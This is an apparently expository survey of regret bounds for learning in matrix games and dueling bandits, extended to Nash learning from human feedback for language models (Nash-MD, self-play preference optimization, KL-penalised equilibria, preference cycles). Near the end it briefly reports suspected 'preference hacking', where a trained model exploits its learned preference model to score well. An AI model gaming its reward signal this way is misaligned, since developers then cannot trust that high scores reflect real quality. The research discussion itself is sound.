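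The guarantee requires the known strategy to give every option a positive probability. The external regret bound grows as the smallest of these probabilities shrinks, and Müller and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable. In the running example, the smallest probability is 1/6. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether a learner that doesn't know the matrix can combine polylogarithmic Nash regret with external regret of order √T.

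### Comparing the learner with the best single option

*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* replaces the value of the game with an easier standard, the most that a player can guarantee by always picking the same option. This pure-strategy maximin value is

v* = max over a of min over b of P(a,b).

In the running example, A's worst result is −0.6, B's is −0.2 and C's is −0.4. The best of these is −0.2, while the value of the game is 0. Pure-strategy maximin regret here is −0.2T minus the learner's total reward.

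Any algorithm with external regret of order √T eventually beats this standard. Tsallis-INF has external regret of at most 8√(nT) + 2, and Nash regret is never larger. The new standard is 0.2 per round lower, so the regret is at most

8√(3T) + 2 − 0.2T.

This expression peaks at 242 after 1,200 rounds and becomes negative after about 4,800. In general, if no pure equilibrium exists and Δ is the gap between the two standards, regret stays below 16n/Δ + 2 however long the game lasts.

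The regret bound is constant in T, rather than logarithmic, because the standard is easy to meet. A learner that always picks B has no regret by this measure, yet it loses by 200,000 over a million rounds to an opponent who always picks A. When no option beats all the others, comparing the learner with a single option is a poor test of whether it has found a good mixture.

The measure is useful when a Condorcet winner exists, because both standards are then zero. In this case Tsallis-INF, using only the outcomes, has Nash regret against any opponent of order

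(1/Δ_min) Σ_d (log T)/Δ_d,

where Δ_d is the winner's margin over option d and Δ_min is the smallest of these margins. The bound for self-play lacks the factor 1/Δ_min. An outside opponent can sometimes pick an option against which the learner's inferior choice does well, so that good and bad choices look almost the same. The paper proves that uninformed learners cannot avoid a dependence of this kind in general.

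For informed learners, the same paper proposes Maximin-UCB, which adds bonuses to the estimated entries and picks the single option whose worst entry is highest. In a preference game with a Condorcet winner, its bound sums (log T)/|P(a,b)| over all pairs in which the learner's option a loses to b. A narrow margin between two poor options therefore increases this bound but not the one for Tsallis-INF. In the running example, Maximin-UCB meets its guarantee even if it loses by 0.2 in every round.

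### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

In September 2026, Zhang extended the log² T bound for Nash regret to every finite game with informed feedback. Zhang's algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing (OPB), works against any adaptive opponent, including in games with several equilibria, and does not need to know T. Like the algorithms of Maiti and colleagues, it starts from an estimated equilibrium strategy and reacts to the opponent's picks. The new difficulty is that the opponent may pick some options far more often than others, so the learner knows some columns of the matrix much better than the rest.

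OPB divides time into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it builds a model of the game from all the data in the current run and keeps that model until some pair of options has come up often enough to justify a new one.

To build the model, OPB first fills in the pairs it has rarely observed. Until it has observed a pair h times, where h is of order log² T, it sets the pair's payoff to 1, the highest possible. This is harmless while the opponent avoids the option in question, because the pair never comes up. If the pair does come up, the model overstates its payoff by at most 2 each round, and after h rounds OPB uses the observed average instead. The total overstatement across all pairs is at most 2nmh.

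OPB then chooses a reference strategy. If there is only one equilibrium strategy, the reference approximates it. If there are several, some leave the learner no room to adjust. For example, if the running example also contained an exact copy of A, a von Neumann winner that used only one of the two could not reduce the weight of the other, which is already zero. OPB looks for a strategy near the middle of the equilibrium set by maximising a sum of logarithms. The sum includes the probability of each of the learner's options and the slack against each opposing option (the amount the strategy earns above the value of the game). A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the sum favours strategies that keep as many of these quantities as possible above zero. In the example, the reference gives weight to both A and its copy. OPB then drops options whose probability remains small, because the regret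 from playing a losing option even occasionally would add up over time.

The next step describes the equilibrium by equations. An equilibrium strategy earns exactly the value of the game against certain opposing options, which Zhang calls binding. In the running example, all three options are binding. The value may be unknown in a general game, so OPB subtracts one binding column from the others. Taking A as the reference column and writing p for the learner's probabilities, the two differences are:

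- B minus A: 0.2 p(A) + 0.2 p(B) − p(C) = 0
- C minus A: −0.6 p(A) + 0.6 p(B) − 0.6 p(C) = 0

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the B equation gives p(C) = 1/6. The C equation then gives p(B) = 1/2, which leaves 1/3 for A, as before.

Some equations can be redundant. If the opponent also has a copy of A, the difference between the copy and A is zero whatever the learner plays. Noisy estimates may still show a small difference, and an algorithm that tried to correct it could make huge adjustments. OPB therefore goes through the columns from the most to the least accurately estimated. It accepts an equation only if a confidence test shows that, even allowing for estimation errors, it is independent of those already accepted.

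During the epoch, OPB lets the strategy deviate from the accepted equations and adjusts it after every round. If the opponent keeps picking C, for example, OPB shifts weight towards B, which beats C. The range of deviation allowed for each equation is proportional to its uncertainty, so a column with 100 times as many observations gets a range one tenth as wide. The range leaves room on both sides of the true equilibrium. OPB also reduces its estimates of how each adjustment affects the payoff, setting an estimate to zero if the true effect might be zero. Without this reduction, an error in the fixed model could push the strategy in the wrong direction round after round.

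The proof of the bound has two cases, depending on how the opponent distributes its picks. If the picks are balanced, the learner soon collects enough data to build a better model, which limits the regret from using the old one. If they are unbalanced, OPB exploits the imbalance and earns more than the value of the game. Once the estimates are accurate enough, this surplus outweighs the extra loss from estimation errors. Each epoch then adds regret of order log T, and the number of epochs also grows like log T, so the total is of order log² T.

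| Algorithm | What the learner sees | Games covered | Order of Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Outcome | Any n by m | √(nT ln n) |
| Matrix-game UCB (O'Donoghue and colleagues) | Outcome and opponent's option | Any n by m | √(nmT), up to logarithms |
| Maiti and colleagues | Noisy matrix and opponent's option | Any n by m | log² T |
| Maiti and colleagues | Outcome and opponent's option | Two by two | log² T |
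| Tsallis-INF (*Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*) | Outcome | Strict pure equilibrium | log T |
| OPB (Zhang) | Outcome and opponent's option | Any n by m | log² T |

The logarithmic bounds in the table have constants that depend on the game. The log² T bound shows that regret can grow more slowly than √T for fixed games, but it does not refute the conjecture by O'Donoghue and colleagues about log T.

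### How large the constant can be

Zhang proves that the regret of OPB is at most C(A) log²(eT), where C(A) is a finite number that depends only on the payoff matrix A. The theorem gives no formula for C(A), and no single constant can work for all matrices of a given size. If all the opponent's options are identical, the game is an ordinary bandit, and for any T every algorithm has regret of order √(nT) on some bandit problem. C(A) must therefore grow without limit as the differences between the learner's options shrink.

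The constant can also be very large for ordinary games, because OPB uses its data conservatively. It works in runs with planned lengths of 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion rounds, and starts from scratch in each run. After a million rounds, a learner is already in the run of 4.3 billion. With three options per player, h is then about 18,000, and the allowance for rarely seen pairs, 2nmh, is about 325,000. On the same scale, the bound for Exp3 is only about 5,100 after a million rounds and reaches 325,000 only after about four billion. A version of OPB for preference games could reduce the constant by using P(b,a) = −P(a,b), so that every duel provides data on two entries.

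The main part of the proof applies only when the accuracy OPB requires of each estimate is fine enough for the game. This accuracy is about 0.10 in the run of 4.3 billion rounds, and it would reach 0.05 only in a run of roughly 10⁴³ rounds. For shorter runs, the theorem holds because C(A) is chosen large enough to cover the worst possible loss.

These figures concern the proof and may greatly overstate the actual regret, but Zhang reports no experiments that could show whether they do. For now, the theorem shows what is possible in the long run, but it gives no reason to prefer OPB to Exp3 or matrix-game UCB in a game of a million rounds.

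### Why OPB does not give polylogarithmic dueling regret

The sparring argument requires both copies of an algorithm to have low external regret. The OPB theorem limits only how much each copy of OPB loses to the other, so the argument doesn't show that two sparring copies have dueling regret of order log² T.

Dueling regret is also harder to keep low because its challenger never actually plays. In the lower-bound example, if C beat A by slightly more than 0.6 and the learner played the winner computed for a slightly smaller margin, C would gain a little per round on average. An outside opponent can get this gain only by picking C almost all the time. OPB would respond by moving weight to B, and the opponent would then no longer gain by picking C.

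In a dueling bandit, no outside opponent reveals the mistake by repeatedly picking C, and noisy duels between A and C reveal it too slowly. The √T lower bound on dueling regret therefore still applies, even though the learner chooses both options.

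## Language models trained toward an equilibrium of human preferences

A language model responds to a prompt by drawing at random from a probability distribution over all possible responses. In dueling-bandit terms, the prompt is the context, each response is an option, and the model is a policy that mixes options. In a duel, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A von Neumann winner is a model whose responses win at least half of these duels, on average, against those of any other model.

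A language model can produce far too many responses to list their margins in a table, so researchers train a second model to predict which response wins each duel. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead trains a reward model to give each response a single score, and trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

### What one score per response leaves out

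Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) is the score of response a, the odds that a beats b are

e^(r(a) − r(b)).

The scores cancel around any loop of duels, so the odds they imply multiply to exactly 1. These scores cannot represent a cycle, because the odds in a cycle are all greater than 1 and so is their product. In the running example, the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and their product is 14.

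A training program will still fit scores to such data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, but not the individual duels. If A, B and C appear equally often, the result is:

| Duel | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 40% |
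| B against C | 70% | 50% |
| C against A | 80% | 60% |

Every fitted rate is 20 points too low in the direction of the cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Scores can express only the transitive part, so the fit here discards the cyclic part. B and C share the top score, so a model trained to maximise it may produce B, C or any mixture of the two, and each of these loses to A or to B.

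The scores also depend on which responses the raters saw. If 80% of the responses are A and the rest are split equally between B and C, C gets the highest score because it does best against A. If the developer trains the model toward C and collects new data, B scores highest, and after that A. Repeated RLHF can therefore keep moving the model around the cycle. A preference model, which takes both responses as input, avoids this problem in principle, because the chance that A beats B doesn't depend on how often they appear.

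### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues train a language model toward the equilibrium of a preference model, with a penalty for departing from a reference model μ, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. They include the penalty because the preference model may be accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and because the reference model may be known to be safe.

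Let W(π,π′) be the probability that a response from model π beats one from π′. On the scale used so far, it is (1 + P(π,π′))/2. The first player maximises, and the second minimises,

J(π,π′) = W(π,π′) − τ KL(π,μ) + τ KL(π′,μ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π,μ) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/μ(y)), is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ rarely gives. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

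Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, the family of methods that includes exponential weights. With a learning rate η, each step does the following:

1. Form an opponent π̄ between the current model and the reference, with π̄(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Make the new probability of each response y proportional to π̄(y) e^(ηW(y,π̄)), which raises the responses that do well against this opponent.

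Plain exponential weights circle the equilibrium and drift outwards, but here the pull toward the reference counteracts the drift. The latest model therefore converges, and there is no need to store all the earlier ones. After T steps, its divergence from the penalised equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a faster rate for a related update, with the divergence shrinking by a constant factor at every step.

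The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Munos and colleagues trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with raters on about 78% of a high-confidence test set, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then trained smaller language models for 10,000 steps each, with τ = 0.008 for the equilibrium methods and 0.05 for RLHF. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model, judged the summaries in place of humans. It made 2,000 comparisons per pair of models, which gave an error margin of at most 2.3 points. In the table, β is the weight of the reference in the opponent.

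| Method | Wins against starting model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Best reply to the starting model (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

A moderate β worked best, but the dip at 0.25 suggests that chance differences between training runs also affected the results. Munos and colleagues say the experiment illustrates the method but does not show that it is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned judges and nobody tuned the settings thoroughly.

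### One model playing itself

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) aim for the equilibrium without a penalty. They call it a minimax winner, which they note is another name for the von Neumann winner. Sparring would require holding two language models in memory and training them against each other, which is notoriously unstable, but they show that one model is enough.

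Suppose two copies of the learner start with the same distribution p. The left copy's average payoff for option a is P(a,p). The right copy's is −P(p,a), which equals P(a,p) because P is skew-symmetric. The copies therefore make the same update and remain identical in every round, so it is enough to simulate one. If a copy's external regret after T rounds is R, no option beats its average distribution by more than 2R/T. With noisy duels, the learner draws both options from p and uses an unbiased estimate of the payoffs, much as REX3 did in 2015 with its single set of weights.

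In practice, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) samples several responses to a prompt and compares them with one another. Each response's reward is the share of the others that it beats, and any standard reinforcement learning method can then maximise this reward. Because the reward depends on the current model's responses, a response that beat most of an earlier model's responses may later earn a low reward.

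Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three options and three groups of raters, each of which cared about only one pair. They varied the group sizes to produce preference cycles with different von Neumann winners. Over 50 million steps, SPO's average choices matched the exact winner almost perfectly, while a method that kept refitting a reward model usually settled on a single option. Refitting the reward model more often made training unstable.

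They also trained a simulated four-legged robot under a rule that a final position loses to any position in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. The robot's main direction of travel kept turning, and its positions over training traced a circle. The average over training looked like the winner, but at any one time the robot's main direction lost to another. When the experimenters flipped some comparisons at random, SPO matched the reward-model method on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others, because it had no model to average out the noise. None of the experiments involved a language model.

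*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) compares the two methods' guarantees. SPO's applies to the average of all its models in the original game, while Nash-MD's applies to the last model in the penalised game.

### How the penalty changes the target

At the penalised equilibrium π*, no small shift of probability between two responses can help. The quantity W(y,π*) − τ ln(π*(y)/μ(y)) must therefore be the same for every response y, which gives

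π*(y) proportional to μ(y) e^(W(y,π*)/τ).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often, but not always. The next table shows the formula's solution for the running example with a uniform reference.

| τ | A | B | C | Largest margin of any option over the mixture |
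|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 35% | 34% | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 48% | 28% | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 0.007 |
| 0 (von Neumann winner) | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0 |

With τ = 1, the equilibrium stays very close to the reference and is slightly easier to beat than uniform choice, which loses by at most 0.067. The equilibrium is close to the von Neumann winner only when the penalty is weak.

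The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. With it, each opposing strategy has exactly one best reply. Two different replies can't both be best, because mixing them gives a smaller penalty than the average of their separate penalties. Suppose there were two equilibria, p and q. In a zero-sum game, either player can swap one equilibrium strategy for another, so p would be a best reply to q. But q is also a best reply to itself, so p and q must be the same.

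In return, the guarantee becomes weaker. For any challenger π′,

W(π′,π*) ≤ ½ + τ [KL(π′,μ) − KL(π*,μ)].

A challenger close to the reference can gain very little, but one that always gives the same unusual response may gain a lot. If that response has 100 tokens (word pieces), each with probability one half under the reference, the challenger's divergence from the reference is about 69. With τ = 0.008 and an equilibrium close to the reference, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the challenger's gain.

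### Why regret can become logarithmic

In the penalised game, the loss in a round is how far the current model's score, penalties included, falls below ½ against the most damaging opponent. Most of the papers count this loss for only one of the two responses, so the learner can use the other purely to gather information. *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) defines a stricter version that adds both players' losses. In both versions the target is the penalised equilibrium, so the √T lower bound on dueling regret does not apply.

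*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved the first regret bound of order log T for general preferences. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current model and one from the reference, refits the preference model, and moves to the refitted model's penalised equilibrium. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the equilibrium probability of any response is between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its reference probability. The learner therefore keeps trying every response that the reference gives, so it explores without an added bonus for uncertainty.

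Without a penalty, the loss in round t is proportional to the estimation error ε, which is roughly 1/√t, so the total loss over T rounds grows as √T. With a penalty, the loss in round t is proportional to the squared error divided by τ, ε²/τ, which is roughly 1/(τt), so the total grows as (ln T)/τ.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* derives this square from two inequalities. Let π be the equilibrium of the estimated game, X the loss of π in the true game, and D the distance between π and the opponent's best reply.

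- Against itself, π scores exactly ½ in both games. Estimation errors therefore matter only to the extent that the reply differs from π, so X is at most of order εD.
- The penalty gives the opponent's payoff a curved peak at the best reply. Copying π, which is a distance D from that peak, costs the opponent at least on the order of τD². Since copying π earns ½, X is at least of order τD².

The second inequality limits D to about √(X/τ). Substituting this into the first gives X ≤ ε√(X/τ), so X ≤ ε²/τ up to constants. The argument holds for any penalty with this kind of curvature, including the Tsallis entropy used by Tsallis-INF.

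The two versions of the running example that forced regret of order √T no longer do so. Their margins differ from the original by ε = 0.5/√T, so the loss per round is about 0.25/(τT). With τ = 0.01, the total loss over T rounds is about 25, whatever the value of T.

### What happens as the penalty shrinks

A developer who wants the original von Neumann winner has to make τ small, which weakens the bounds. Wu and colleagues' bound contains a factor of e^(1/τ), which becomes e^(9/τ) when every term is included, according to the paper on bilinear preferences. The larger factor is about 8,000 for τ = 1 and about 10³⁹ for τ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' simulation used six options and τ = 1. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods that seek out uncertain responses, but its regret grew at a similar rate. The equilibrium stays near the reference when τ = 1, so the simulation provides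 little evidence about weak penalties.

In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) remove another factor, the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a class of models can surprise a learner and can be huge for flexible models. Their bound for numerical rewards still contains e^(2/τ). They also extend the approach to comparisons, and find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, while explicit exploration does when it is weak.

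The bilinear paper avoids exponential factors by assuming diverse features. Its regret bound is of order (log T)²/τ or √T, whichever is smaller, but both terms also depend heavily on the number of features. With ten features, τ = 1 and constants dropped, each term exceeds a million after a million rounds, so the theorem is more useful for describing growth rates than actual performance.

For ordinary bandits with numerical rewards, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that the deterioration is partly unavoidable. With K options and T rounds, regret is at least of order (K/τ) log(τ²T/K) when τ is above √(K/T). Below that threshold, regret is again of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. With 50 options and a million rounds, the threshold is about τ = 0.007. The lower bound grows like 1/τ rather than exponentially, which suggests that the exponential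 factors in games come from the proofs.

| Result | Feedback | Growth with T | Dependence on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | log T | Exponential in 1/τ |
| Wang and colleagues | Numerical rewards | log² T | (1/τ) e^(2/τ) |
| *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* | Comparisons, diverse features | log² T or √T | 1/τ, or none |
| *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (lower bound) | Numerical rewards | log T, then √T | 1/τ, then none |

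A rough calculation shows why the penalty does not make the original equilibrium faster to learn. With a uniform reference over K options, the penalised equilibrium can lose by up to about τ ln K per round, and learning it adds about (ln T)/τ in total. Apart from logarithms, the sum T τ ln K + (ln T)/τ is smallest when τ is about 1/√T, which makes the total regret of order √T again.

### How often preferences cycle

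If raters' preferences rarely cycle, a reward model loses little. Most of the available measurements of cycling come from artificial judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct compare responses from two public datasets and found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases for overall quality and 8.5% for instruction following. Noise alone could explain these rates. A judge with a consistent ranking that errs on a fraction e of comparisons produces a cycle in e(1 − e) of all triples, which is 10.8% when e is about 12%.

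The PaLM 2 comparisons by Munos and colleagues contain a cycle too. RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a model with averaged weights, and that model beat RLHF, but each won only about 51% of the time, well within the margin of error. One Nash-MD model beat all 13 others, so the 14 models had a Condorcet winner, as did the pooled LMArena votes.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests preference models on cycles, but has to construct them by changing the criterion between comparisons, for example by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 items can show whether a model can learn a cycle, but not how common cycles are.

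Some developers treat cycles as errors to repair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often intransitive, but uses Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation and corrects or down-weights comparisons that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. Its combination of human and machine labelling reached 84% agreement on subjective questions, against 76% for human labelling alone. This approach is reasonable if the cycles are mistakes, but it removes real information if they come from groups of people who disagree, as in the three-voter example.

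*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports the second explanation for language models' own choices, modelling them as a mixture of several consistent rankings. To settle the question for people, researchers would need many raters to compare every pair among the same three responses, across many prompts. Without that evidence, the case for equilibrium training rests more on the effects cycles would have than on how often they occur.

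### Whether users want randomised answers

Language models usually sample their responses, so their output is already random without an equilibrium. If one response to a prompt beats all the others, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that response. For a question with a single correct answer, any remaining variation comes from the penalty.

Munos and colleagues argue that when people's preferences differ, choosing randomly among several responses serves them better than always giving the one with the highest reward. In their example, three types of people each care about one pair of responses. When the types are almost equally common, the equilibrium gives each of the three responses a probability near one third. A small change in how common each type is shifts these probabilities only slightly, but it can make a reward maximiser switch to a different response.

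The equilibrium's smooth response to small errors depends on the preference cycle. Swamy and colleagues worry about two responses that each please half of the raters, because a tiny error in the scores makes a reward maximiser choose the same one every time. But an unpenalised equilibrium also puts all its weight on one response if that response's estimated win rate is 50.1%. A penalty with τ = 0.05 and a reference that splits evenly between the two keeps the mixture at about 50.5% to 49.5%. The same penalty on a reward model gives 52% to 48%, so here the penalty preserves variety, and it hardly matters whether training targets the equilibrium or the reward.

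Each user still sees only one draw, which may be the response that user likes least. Neither founding paper includes a survey of how users felt about getting different answers to the same question.

### Whether the equilibrium survives approximate training

Small errors in the estimated margins do little harm, as in the earlier algorithms. The danger is that a preference model may be far less accurate for unusual responses, and that training then pushes the language model toward those responses.

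In the summarisation experiment, self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time when scored by the preference model used in training, after subtracting the penalty. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it won only 48.9% of the time. The model trained as a best reply to the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to RLHF in 85% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a model learns to exploit the preference model when facing one particular opponent.

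The theorems also assume conditions that training does not meet. For τ = 0.008, the Nash-MD bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 1.25 million exact steps, whereas the experiment used 10,000 approximate ones. Munos and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of past models. This takes little computation but does not average the models' response probabilities, and the resulting models lost to the best Nash-MD model. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves fast convergence without a penalty, but only if some equilibrium uses every option. Language models do not meet this condition because they can produce many bad responses that no equilibrium would use.

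Instead of training the language model, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples N responses to each prompt from the reference model, compares every pair using a preference model, and computes an equilibrium over the N responses. The distance from equilibrium is at most on the order of the preference model's error times a coverage factor, which is large when good responses are rare under the reference model. The small game is easy to solve, but 100 samples require 4,950 comparisons per prompt, and a better solver cannot correct the preference model's errors.
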